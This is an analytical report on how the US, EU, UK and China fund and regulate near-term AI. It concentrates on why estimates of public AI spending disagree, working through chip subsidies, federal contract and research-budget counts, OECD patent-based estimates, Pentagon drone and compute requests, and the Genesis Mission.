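# Government investment and regulation of near-term AI in the EU, US, UK and China, compared with clean-tech and satellite programmes

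## What do governments fund and regulate when they speak of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Governments now treat it as a strategic technology. They want their own firms to master it, and they worry about others having it. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China all spend public money on AI and have rules for some of its uses. Government documents often address both its benefits and its risks. President Trump presented AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack when he signed an order on AI security in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

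US law defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people and whose outputs influence a real or virtual environment (U.S. Code, 2024). This covers both a bank's fraud filter and the newest chatbot. In September 2026, Trump told every executive agency to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order keeps the old statutory definition, while AI developers typically use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The label on a US budget line is therefore a poor guide to how capable the AI is. For example, the Energy Department has announced awards for "Super Intelligence for science", and one of the projects is an AI tool for reasoning about what lies underground.

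### Near-term and transformative AI

Near-term AI means systems in use now or deployable within a few years, together with the policy questions they raise. For example, employers already use software to screen job applicants, which raises questions that employment lawyers know well, such as whether it discriminates and who reviews a rejection. Transformative AI means AI capable of changing economies and societies as much as the industrial revolution did. An example would be a system, or a set of systems, that could do most economically relevant tasks and so replace the majority of current jobs.

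*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019), the source of that second example, compares four earlier definitions of the term and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. It proposes three levels instead. AI is narrowly transformative if it could change one domain in a practically irreversible way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. It is transformative if the change reaches most of life, as it did with electricity, and radically transformative if the change matches that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition above requires the radical level, so AI that changed the economy only as much as electricity did would not meet it.

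*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020), a well-known critique of the division between near-term and long-term AI, argues that researchers who use these labels conflate four separate scales: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. An issue can be near-term on one scale and long-term on another. If today's algorithms entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, for example, the capability is current but the impact is long-term. The paper also shows this confusion within single definitions, including one that defined "near-term" by when an issue arises and "long-term" by how advanced the AI is.

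They saw two drawbacks. People neglect the middle ground, such as how existing trends will affect a given sector in five to ten years, and they argue past each other. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon.

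Later events have strengthened the critique. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone listed conversational language models as one plausible path to change on the scale of electricity. Such models are now everyday products, so they count as near-term, although their possible effects are no smaller. Yet two-way splits survive because they are convenient. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, cites Prunkl and Whittlestone's caution but still separates "proximate" from "structural" safety, on the grounds that each places different demands on institutions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses something closer to three groups: immediate risks, such as criminal misuse; social effects that build up over time; and catastrophic risks.

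From here on, this report classifies policies as near-term or transformative only by the capability of the AI they target. It discusses timing, certainty and severity separately where they matter. A harm from hiring software therefore counts as near-term however long it lasts, and a law against AI that could remake the economy counts as transformative even if its sponsors expect such AI in two years. Rules for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached, can serve either purpose, which makes it harder to measure how governments divide their attention.

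### The tools of support

Much of the public money that helps AI is not labelled as AI funding. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays critical of current policy, warns that a search for programmes earmarked for AI will miss support for its inputs: compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models), data and labour. One such input programme, the US Commerce Department's support for chip factories, is the largest source of examples below. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, examined it in *Semiconductors* (2026). The procurement example comes from *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for comparing national policies.

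| Tool | What the government does | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Pays for research without asking for the money back | Energy Department awards for AI in science | Giella |
| Procurement | Buys AI for its own use | An agency pays for translation or fraud-detection software | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| Subsidy | Covers part of a firm's costs | $225 million towards a Bosch chip plant in California | GAO |
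| Tax credit | Cuts the tax bill of firms that invest as it wishes | The US Treasury's credit for advanced manufacturing | GAO |
| Loan | Lends, often on terms a bank would not offer | $1.3 billion to USA Rare Earth for mining and magnets | GAO |
| Equity | Takes shares in a firm | 9.9 percent of Intel, worth $8.9 billion at the time | GAO |
| State investment fund | Pools public money to buy stakes in many firms | The fund for chip start-ups that Congress told Commerce to create | GAO |
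| Public compute | Builds or rents computing power and shares it out | Over €1 billion for French public supercomputers | AI Now Institute |

State investment funds matter most in China, where "guidance funds" take stakes in firms and try to attract private capital. On public compute, Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a national supercomputer, a company's training cluster and a commercial cloud region give different kinds of access, and that a machine's peak speed does not show who may use it. Under the Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025 and aimed at scientists, the Energy Department is to join federal supercomputers and datasets into one platform for AI experiments, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

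The tools also overlap. Intel gave the US government shares in return for easier terms on a subsidy it already had. Each tool also appears differently in government accounts. A grant is gone once the government has paid it, a loan should be repaid, and shares may rise or fall in value. A tax credit appears as uncollected revenue, which economists call a tax expenditure, so a list of spending programmes can omit it.

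The AI Now Institute objects that in many public-private schemes the state carries most of the risk while firms collect the profit. Commerce's recent demands for shares partly meet that objection, since taxpayers now share in any gains. But GAO also found that Commerce had dropped profit-sharing agreements for two chip projects and revised a third.

### The tools of regulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025, including some forms of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for it in other settings. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a proposal from two members of the US Congress to ban a form of AI that does not yet exist.

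Product requirements let companies sell an AI system if they meet certain conditions. In the EU, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software for screening job applicants, must document the system, manage its risks, provide for human oversight and keep monitoring it once it is on the market. EU legislators have changed the timetable for several of these duties. A licence requirement is stricter in one respect, because an authority must give approval first. US exporters, for example, need a licence before they ship certain advanced AI chips to China.

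Disclosure rules require a firm to reveal information about its product, but not to change it. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to give technical information to the businesses that build on those models. Liability applies after harm has occurred. If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, a court may order the maker to pay damages, and that possibility gives the maker a reason to test the car properly beforehand.

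Governments also issue voluntary guidance, such as the risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST. Prabhakar and colleagues insist that these instruments are not interchangeable. Guidance may explain good practice in more detail than a statute but carry no penalty, while a statute may create a duty but leave the details to later rules. Counting a country's AI laws is therefore a bad way to measure how strictly it regulates AI.

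Support and regulation also overlap. A government that buys software can refuse any supplier that fails its safety tests, which makes those tests a form of regulation. The AI Now Institute goes further and treats regulatory strategy as part of industrial policy, the effort to build up chosen industries. On that view, a decision to leave AI firms alone is also a form of support. This view has some merit, but it extends the idea of support far beyond anything a budget could record.

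### One sum of money, from announcement to payment

Figures for public support can describe very different things, as the American chip programme shows. Congress first authorised the programme in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, which allowed the Commerce Department to help chip factories but gave it no money to do so. In 2021 President Biden announced $50 billion for semiconductors as part of his American Jobs Plan, and the White House press release *ICYMI* promoted an article by Intel's chief executive praising the idea. The $50 billion was a request, which Congress could grant, change or ignore.

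In this case Congress agreed, and the CHIPS Act of 2022 appropriated $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Budget Authority* (2022) explains that the Treasury sets no money aside when Congress makes an appropriation. Instead, the agency gains the power to make commitments that the Treasury will later honour. These commitments, such as signing a contract or hiring an employee, are called obligations. The payments that follow are called outlays, and they may come years afterwards.

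GAO noted in an earlier audit that Commerce took two years to set up an office, write rules and review applications, and made its first factory award only in September 2024. Signed awards are the nearest public measure of what Commerce has obligated. By mid-July 2026 they came to $31.7 billion in direct funding for 24 companies, out of $35.5 billion that GAO counted as available. Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion as of April 2026, about a third of the appropriation. All of these figures are correct, and any of them could be reported as US "spending" on chip factories.

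Even the $13.1 billion paid so far is mostly weak evidence of finished factories. Firms normally collect their money as they reach milestones, such as finishing a building or installing equipment. But Intel had received $7.9 billion of the total, largely because the Commerce Department had removed Intel's remaining milestones in August 2025 in return for shares in the company, and had agreed to treat its projects as complete once it had spent enough on eligible costs.

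Governments can also cancel funding they have already awarded. Commerce cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion, most of it in a single agreement with the non-profit that was to run a national chip research centre. By the time of GAO's report, Commerce had spent about $507 million of the $11 billion for research, or roughly 5 percent. A total of the awards signed as of January 2025 would therefore have overstated actual spending many times over.

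Some headline totals never pass through these stages. A "mobilised" total combines a public contribution with a larger amount of private money that a government hopes to attract or that companies have promised. According to the AI Now Institute, France set aside a little over €1 billion for public supercomputers and sought €7 billion from private institutional investors for AI. Adding the two would give a total of more than €8 billion, of which only about an eighth would be public. In Britain, Microsoft pledged nearly twice the roughly $1.5 billion that the government was putting into compute. Such totals do not show whether the private investors would have spent the money anyway. Economists use the term "additionality" for the private spending that would not have happened without the public share, and an announcement cannot establish how much of it there is.

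Much of the gap between competing totals for AI spending comes from choices like these and from differences in how much of a chip programme is counted as AI.

### Why clean technology and satellites

This report compares AI spending with spending on clean technology and satellite programmes because sums in the billions are hard to judge on their own. Clean technology covers low-carbon energy and transport, chiefly solar and wind power, batteries, electric vehicles, hydrogen and carbon capture. Satellite programmes are state-funded systems for navigation, Earth observation or communication. Governments have called both strategic and have funded both for decades. The US Defense Department began work on the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973, and Congress created its first tax credits for solar energy in 1978. Both fields have been funded long enough to show results, unlike most AI programmes.

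The pair is also useful because governments fund each differently. Taxpayers bought GPS, the American military runs it, and anyone with a receiver can use the signal for free. Solar panels and electric cars mostly belong to the households and firms that buy them. The state lowers their price through the tax system or through charges on electricity bills, and the gains are shared between the buyer, the manufacturer and everybody who would otherwise live with the emissions.

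AI resembles both clean tech and satellite programmes. Private companies own the leading models and sell access to them, much as manufacturers sell solar panels, but armed forces and intelligence agencies want the technology for reasons closer to those behind GPS. Neither comparison is exact. A solar farm's output is measured in kilowatt-hours, but no such unit exists for a language model that drafts letters in one office and checks computer code in the next. Chips are an input to AI, so some of the same spending would appear on both sides of a comparison with semiconductors, although they might look like a closer match.

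## How much public money goes to AI, and why do the estimates disagree?

National accounts do not yet show AI as a separate item. Statisticians added it to the international accounting rules only in March 2025. In *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) expect the first national estimates under those rules by 2030. Until then, anyone estimating a total must decide what to count. Recent estimates range from about $2 billion a year for American research to €69 billion for the EU's public sector.

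The €69 billion comes from Fonteneau and colleagues, who worked for the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and the European Commission. They estimated how much of Europe's spending on broad items such as software and staff concerned AI. The American counts start from individual awards or budgets. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, adds up American awards and European contracts whose text mentions AI. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, covers only federal contracts. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House report to Congress, lists what each agency budgets for AI research.

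| Count | Scope | Figure | Status | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | US grants, contracts and similar agreements, 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion | Obligated | Trends in US awards, and who makes them |
| Stanford HAI | Contracts in European countries, including the UK, 2013–2024 | $3.7 billion | Awarded, often as a ceiling | Which governments openly buy AI |
| Denford and colleagues | US federal contracts, September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | Obligated | What agencies have ordered under contracts labelled AI |
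| Denford and colleagues | The same contracts | $91.8 billion | Maximum possible value | How much agencies could still order |
| National Science and Technology Council | US federal AI research, fiscal year 2024 | $2.2 billion, or $3.9 billion on a wider definition | Final budget authority | How much AI research Washington funds |
| National Science and Technology Council | The same, fiscal year 2026 | $1.8 billion, or $2.8 billion on the wider definition | Requested | What the President wanted to change |
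| Fonteneau and colleagues | EU public sector, 2023 | €69 billion | Estimated | The rough scale of AI-related staff and equipment in public services |

### Counting awards

Stanford HAI starts from public records of who received government money. The US records cover grants, contracts and "other transaction agreements", which are flexible deals outside normal procurement rules. The EU records come from the official online journal of public tenders, and the UK records come from several procurement databases.

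To identify AI spending, Stanford HAI next translates the European texts into English and searches all the records for a long list of AI terms, so a contract for a "neural network" can count even if the term "AI" doesn't appear in it. Two language models then score how likely each match is to concern AI. Staff read the matches that score below 20 percent, along with every high-value tender. This should remove most false matches, but it does not separate the AI part of an award from the rest. If a tenth of a $2 million cancer grant goes to software that reads scans, the method can count the full $2 million.

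Long contracts cause a related problem. If a ten-year ship maintenance contract gained an AI task in its eighth year, Stanford HAI's earlier editions would have counted it from its first year. Stanford HAI now counts only the transactions that follow the first mention of AI. This change lowered its total, especially for the early years, so figures from older editions are not comparable with the new ones.

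On the new basis, the US government committed about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024: $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and $0.65 billion in other agreements. European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same period, including $1.6 billion from the UK, $505 million from Germany and $320 million from France.

The US total is more than five times the European one, but only the US total includes grants, which make up over three quarters of it. Stanford HAI left out European grants because it could not find comparable data. Those grants are substantial. The research group Eticas, whose work Fonteneau and colleagues summarise, traced €10 billion of EU funding for AI projects between 2014 and 2020, far more than the contracts total for all the European countries over twelve years.

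American and European spending on contracts alone looks almost equal, at $3.9 billion and $3.7 billion, but these figures also measure different things. The American figure counts obligations, while the European one counts the value of awards. Many of these awards are framework agreements, which let public bodies buy up to a limit over several years, and the full limit is included in the total even if they spend less. The European figure also leaves out some spending, because EU law requires publication only for tenders above certain values and Northern Ireland's data are missing. It is therefore hard to tell whether $3.7 billion overstates or understates contract spending. Recent growth is also hard to interpret. Germany made 40 percent of its twelve-year total in 2024, which may reflect a real surge or a few agreements with high limits.

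US records are also incomplete. Stanford HAI cites a GAO audit that found 49 federal agencies, with more than $5 billion in net outlays of all kinds, had not reported to the main spending database for fiscal year 2022.

### Searching contract descriptions

Denford and colleagues used a simpler search, for federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. They found 1,743 that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts. Their potential value was $91.8 billion, nearly thirteen times as much.

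Most of that potential value sits in contracts that set general terms and leave the price of each order for later. An agency might sign an agreement worth up to $10 billion and order $50 million of work in the first year. The supplier can announce a $10 billion contract, but the government owes it only for what it has ordered. The $91.8 billion is therefore the most that agencies could spend under these agreements and their other AI contracts, and it would be wrong to report it as spending. Denford and colleagues sometimes blur the two, as when they use potential value to calculate the Defense Department's share of federal AI "spend" as 98.9 percent.

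A search for two terms misses contracts for "machine learning" or "computer vision" if their descriptions never mention AI, and it includes large IT contracts in which AI is one item among many. Now that AI attracts money and attention, officials also have more reason to mention it in contract descriptions, so the count would rise even if they bought the same software as before.

Spending has almost certainly grown, but the growth rates are rough. Denford and colleagues report $675 million obligated in their previous round and a 966 percent increase since, but the earlier round covered about twenty months and the latest about thirty. The article's contract counts are also inconsistent, with 489 for the whole of the previous round but 657 for the Defense Department alone.

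Their $7.2 billion also exceeds the $4.6 billion that Stanford HAI found in contracts and other agreements over twelve years. Rapid growth in 2025 and early 2026, which Stanford HAI did not cover, may explain part of the difference. Stanford HAI's stricter treatment of old contracts may explain some of the rest. Neither team has published a reconciliation, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### Adding up research budgets

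Agencies also report their own spending on AI. The National Science and Technology Council divides federal research on computing and networks into twelve categories, including AI, and each agency states its budget for each category. Agencies reported $2,237 million for AI in fiscal year 2024 and an estimated $2,357 million for 2025. For 2026 the President requested $1,834 million, 22 percent less than the 2025 estimate.

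Yet the same document gives the 2026 request for AI research as $2.8 billion. This figure combines the $1,834 million with $989 million of AI-relevant work from the other categories, which is listed in a separate table. For example, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, requested $802 million for managing and analysing large datasets. All of this is counted under data, but NIH judged that $323 million of it would also advance AI, so that part appears in the separate table too. Both totals are correct, but comparing the narrow one for 2026 with the wide one for another year would be misleading.

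The total under the wider definition is a rough estimate, although it is reported with decimals. NIH attributed 40.3 percent of its data research to AI in 2024, in 2025 and in its request for 2026, and its shares for other categories barely changed. This suggests that NIH applied fixed percentages to its budgets rather than counting AI projects each year. NIH supplies well over half of the AI-relevant money outside the main category, so much of the wider total depends on those percentages.

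The proposed cut is deeper under the wider definition, at about a third, from $4,191 million in 2025 to $2,823 million in 2026. Funding at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main funder of university research outside medicine, would have fallen from $549 million to $412 million in the AI category and from $341 million to $105 million for AI-relevant work in other categories. A few budget lines would have risen slightly, including AI research at the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons.

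The National Science and Technology Council offers two explanations for the lower figures. Agencies tend to spend more on high-priority research than they first requested, because they receive and fund more good proposals, and they are also looking for savings. The first explanation has some merit, so requests are best compared with earlier requests. The 2025 figure for the AI category also includes about $105 million of supplemental funding on top of regular budgets. But the tendency to spend more than requested can hardly explain why NSF's request for all computing research was 57 percent below the 2025 level.

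The supplement appeared in May 2026, but its request dates from May 2025, and the Council warns that final spending may differ.

### The United States in 2024, counted twice

The year 2024 allows a direct test, because Stanford HAI and the National Science and Technology Council both cover it.

- **Awards:** $5.05 billion in grants + $0.69 billion in contracts + $0.12 billion in other agreements = $5.86 billion.
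- **Research budgets:** $2,237 million in the AI category + $1,674 million of AI work in other categories = $3,911 million, or about $3.91 billion.

The awards count is $1.95 billion, or about 50%, higher. Timing may explain a small part of the gap, since the government's fiscal year ends in September. Purchases explain more of it, because the contracts and other agreements, worth $0.81 billion together, include AI that agencies buy for their own use, while the budget count covers only research. But the grants alone exceed the whole research budget by more than $1.1 billion. This seems odd at first, because the research budget also includes work in the government's own laboratories, whose staff do not need grants.

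NSF accounts for much of the disagreement. According to Stanford HAI, it made 37.6 percent of AI-related grants in 2024, which comes to about $1.9 billion. NSF itself reported $825 million for AI on the wider definition, and $1.9 billion is nearly as much as it reported for all its computing research that year. The most likely explanation is that the keyword search picks up grants in biology, physics or engineering whose researchers use machine learning as a tool. A biologist who trains a model to sort images of cells is using AI, but the grant mainly pays for biology. Including such grants helps show how far AI has spread through publicly funded science, but it overstates what the government spends on improving AI.

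Which department appears to spend the most on AI depends on how the spending is measured. The Defense Department accounts for almost all federal AI spending only when measured by contract ceilings, with 98.9 percent of the potential contract value that Denford and colleagues found. Its share is about 21 percent of the 2024 research budget on the wider definition, and about 12 percent of the awards Stanford HAI counted for that year. NIH and NSF work mainly through grants, so a search limited to contracts misses nearly all of their money.

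### Multiplying the national accounts

Fonteneau and colleagues estimated AI spending from official totals rather than from individual AI projects. They took what each EU country spent in 2023 on ten broad items, such as computer hardware, software, research, staff training and the pay of IT specialists. They multiplied each total by an AI intensity coefficient, an estimate of AI's share of it. For hardware, software and telecommunications equipment, the coefficient is the country's number of AI patents divided by its number of patents in information and communication technology (ICT).

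Take an imaginary country whose public bodies spend €500 million on computer hardware. Its inventors file 200 ICT patents and 40 AI patents.

AI coefficient = 40 ÷ 200 = 0.2

AI hardware = €500 million × 0.2 = €100 million

Even if the public bodies buy the same computers the next year, the estimate rises to €150 million if the inventors file 60 AI patents and falls to zero if they file none.

The method produces results just as strange for real countries. Fonteneau and colleagues found no AI patents for Romania, Slovakia or Slovenia, so their main estimate for AI hardware and software there is zero. Lithuania's coefficient is 1.33, which can exceed 1 because the lists of AI patents and ICT patents use different definitions. The method therefore puts Lithuania's spending on AI hardware at €429 million, although the same arithmetic implies that it spent only about €322 million on all hardware.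 The EU-wide estimate for data and equipment fell in 2023, largely because AI's share of patents had fallen.

Estimating AI purchases from patents assumes that products on the market contain AI in the same proportion as patents do, and that customers buy products in that proportion. Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and argue that nothing better is available without detailed data from firms. Trade is the obvious difficulty, since a Romanian hospital can buy American AI servers regardless of what Romanian inventors patent.

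Their main estimate for 2023 is €257 billion, made up of €188 billion of private and €69 billion of public investment. They tested it by mixing other indicators into the coefficients, such as the share of IT specialists who work on AI. The EU total was steadier than the national figures. It fell by only 6 percent, while Romania's rose by 77 percent and Greece's fell by 35 percent. They also raised and lowered the coefficients according to how much they vary between countries, which gave a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. All these tests still rely on indirect indicators, and none checks the estimate against actual purchases.

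### What the €69 billion contains

The figure for public spending in Europe is much larger than the American ones, but about 70 percent of it, or €48 billion, is the pay of IT specialists. Research comes to €5.4 billion and computer hardware to less than €3 billion. University teachers' pay adds only €0.3 billion, and that figure depends on a weak estimate of the share of degrees in AI, which assumes that every university offers 200 courses.

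The pay of IT specialists matters far more, and the data behind it are hardly firmer. Fonteneau and colleagues had no national figures for people who work on AI, so they divided the number of student places on university programmes with AI content in 2020–21 by the number of IT specialists with degrees. By this measure, 57 percent of Romania's IT specialists work on AI, and none of Slovenia's do. They then count all of the AI specialists' pay as investment, whereas national accounts would include only the part that reflects time spent creating software. They defend this by arguing that AI is immature, so most work on it builds something for the future. That argument may suit a team developing a new system, but it applies much less well to a technician maintaining an old one.

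The authors also explain how they calculated labour costs for public and private employers, but not how they divided the specialists between them. Their pay totals for the two sectors are surprisingly close, at €48 billion for the public sector and €53 billion for the private sector, which includes the whole software industry. If they applied the same headcount to both, the public figure is much too high.

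"Public" also has an unusual meaning here. It covers public administration and defence, education and health, whoever owns the organisation, so it includes private hospitals but not state-owned railways. Money is counted in the sector that invests it, not the one that supplied it, so a government grant that pays for a company's AI research adds to the private total. The €69 billion therefore does not measure how much European governments support AI firms, and comparing it with the $3.9 billion American research budget would be meaningless.

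The wide definition has already caused confusion about policy. In 2018 the EU set a target of €20 billion a year in combined public and private AI investment by 2030. OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* compares this with the new estimate and describes the target as "largely met" in 2023, although on these figures European investment was almost thirteen times the target. The Commission's own research centre had put total investment in 2020 at no more than €16 billion. Investment grew after that, but most of the increase must come from counting more things as AI.

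### Money outside the counts

None of the three American counts includes tax credits, loans or equity purchases, such as the government's stake in Intel. Leaving these out matters even more for China, where the state invests through guidance funds. Outside researchers studying China also rely on estimates of AI's share of spending.

The estimates also leave out secret work, and nobody outside government can say how much there is. Public award databases exclude classified contracts, and Fonteneau and colleagues note that detailed data on defence and security are scarcer than for other fields. The National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies' research arm take part in the programme that the National Science and Technology Council reports on, but the council's research budget tables have no line for either.

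## What does the United States fund, and which AI uses does it regulate?

The largest federal sums for AI are in the defence budget, and most of them have been requested but not yet approved. Civilian support takes more forms, including research awards, chip subsidies, sites for data centres and government shares in companies. Rules on how people use AI come mainly from the states and from laws that predate AI, because federal AI laws cover only narrow problems.

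### The Pentagon's drone and AI requests

In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own section for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion. Most of the money was for vehicles rather than AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*: $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater craft and $210 million for ground vehicles. The software that lets these machines work together accounted for $1.2 billion, about 9 percent of the total.

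For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), about 240 times the $225.9 million it received in 2026. DAWG tests drones and the software that coordinates them. It absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era effort to buy thousands of cheap drones. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, only $1 billion of the request was in the base budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a separate reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

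The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department, divides the $53.6 billion as follows:

| Purpose | Requested | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying drones for air, sea and land | $16.85 billion | 31% |
| Defending against enemy drones | $14.40 billion | 27% |
| Logistics, such as leased sites and container platforms | $13.53 billion | 25% |
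| Software and controls that let drones work together | $4.50 billion | 8% |
| Personnel, exercises and upkeep | $4.32 billion | 8% |

Drones and logistics make up 57 percent of the money, and counter-drone defences bring the total to 84 percent. Some of that hardware will contain AI, for example to recognise a target or to navigate without GPS, but the overview does not give the amount. The 8 percent for software is therefore a minimum for AI. Software's share was similar in the previous year's request, so the increase in funding was mainly a plan to buy far more machines. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said that all the drone money would go into existing systems and technologies. This spending therefore counts as near-term AI.

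The bigger AI request, in the same reconciliation package but outside DAWG, was $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", meaning computing centres for military use, many of them government-owned. The department argues that its offices now buy clusters of AI chips separately, which wastes money and leaves the clusters unconnected. It wants large centres for training models, regional centres near its combat commands and container-sized units for the field. A further $2.4 billion would go to classified "AI-enabled deterrence" and $500 million to projects such as automated intelligence reports.

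AI infrastructure, deterrence and projects: $46 billion + $2.4 billion + $0.5 billion = $48.9 billion

With DAWG's coordination software: $48.9 billion + $4.5 billion = $53.4 billion

The $53.4 billion is almost fourteen times what federal agencies reported for AI research in 2024, even on the wider definition. But it was a request that depended entirely on the reconciliation bill, while the research figure was final budget authority.

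### What Congress did with the requests

Congress has not passed that bill. By August, three of the four defence committees had written their bills, and none included any of the $350 billion sought through reconciliation (McDougal, 2026, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*). The House had passed a Pentagon funding bill in July (McDaniel, 2026, *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars*). The House Appropriations Committee had approved $1 billion for DAWG, the same as the base request (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*).

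The Senate Appropriations Committee offered more in November. Its *Defense, 2027* sets out $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the military services. If the $3 billion is on top of the $1 billion base request, DAWG would get about $4 billion, which is 7 percent of what the Pentagon requested but still about eighteen times DAWG's 2026 budget.

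The prospects for the $46 billion in computing look worse. The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into the ordinary budget, but long-term munitions contracts, missile defence and F-35 fighters appear to take about $56 billion of it. That leaves roughly $13 billion for everything else.

None of this is final. The Senate text was still a committee draft in mid-November, and the Pentagon began the fiscal year in October on a continuing resolution, which extends the previous year's funding. More than 150 new military programmes face delays, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by Breaking Defense. On November 18 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called it an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes for a large defence package, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether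 Senate GOP can pass*. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Republicans had discussed a smaller bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, but McDougal expected most of that money to cover costs of the war with Iran, especially munitions.

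Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion for mass drone production in October. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but the department's overview places the whole $53.6 billion in the reconciliation request, so the two figures probably describe the same money. If the reconciliation bill fails, the Pentagon could still buy more drones by giving up some expensive traditional weapons, an option raised by its technology chief, Emil Michael, in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026).

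The disagreement is partly about how to pay. Hurst defended reconciliation money as flexible, because the Pentagon has longer to commit it and can adjust as technology changes. The Senate Appropriations Committee objects in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that companies will not build factories on the strength of one-time money. It also complains that the Pentagon had obligated only half of its 2025 reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress passed them. By the start of October, however, the Pentagon had obligated $142 billion of the roughly $152 billion that McDougal counts. The objection about factories is stronger, since a drone maker needs to know whether orders will continue after 2027.

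Ordinary AI software has a different funding problem. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) explains that commands usually buy planning software from their operations budgets. Those budgets also pay for training and maintenance, and the Iran war had drained them. In June 2026 the President told national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Later that month the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, with no dedicated line for AI software. Lackey acknowledges that his company sells such software, so his call for a dedicated line is self-interested. But his account of the budgets helps explain why a drone request worth tens of billions would do little for an officer who wants to buy a better planning tool.

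### The Genesis Mission and its $5 billion

The Genesis Mission is the main civilian AI programme. It started with $320 million in AI awards, largely for national laboratories, which the Energy Department announced in December 2025 (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). The department announced another $293 million in March 2026. In July 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission, with commitments from more than 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

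Most of the $5 billion appears to be redirected from existing funding. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, says that the mission began without extra funding and that the $293 million was not new investment. Redirecting money can still change what scientists do, even though it doesn't increase their total funding.

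The physics organisation AIP reports that the Energy Department put in over $250 million for research awards, and that the Defense Department said it was on track to commit over $200 million from fiscal year 2026 and a further $1.3 billion. If all of this counts towards the $5 billion, nearly two thirds of that total must come from other commitments.

Private partners promised more than $800 million on top of the federal total, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Some of that may be in kind. For example, Google's $40 million consists of cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models. A laboratory can use these to run experiments but not to pay researchers.

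Kratsios told the committee that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* reports that NSF received about $8.8 billion in each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026 but that the President requested only $4.0 billion for 2027. That $4.8 billion cut would nearly equal the whole Genesis announcement. Congress may refuse the cut, but researchers may not receive the money even if Congress appropriates it. Committee members asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the agency was holding up, and he said he did not know the details.

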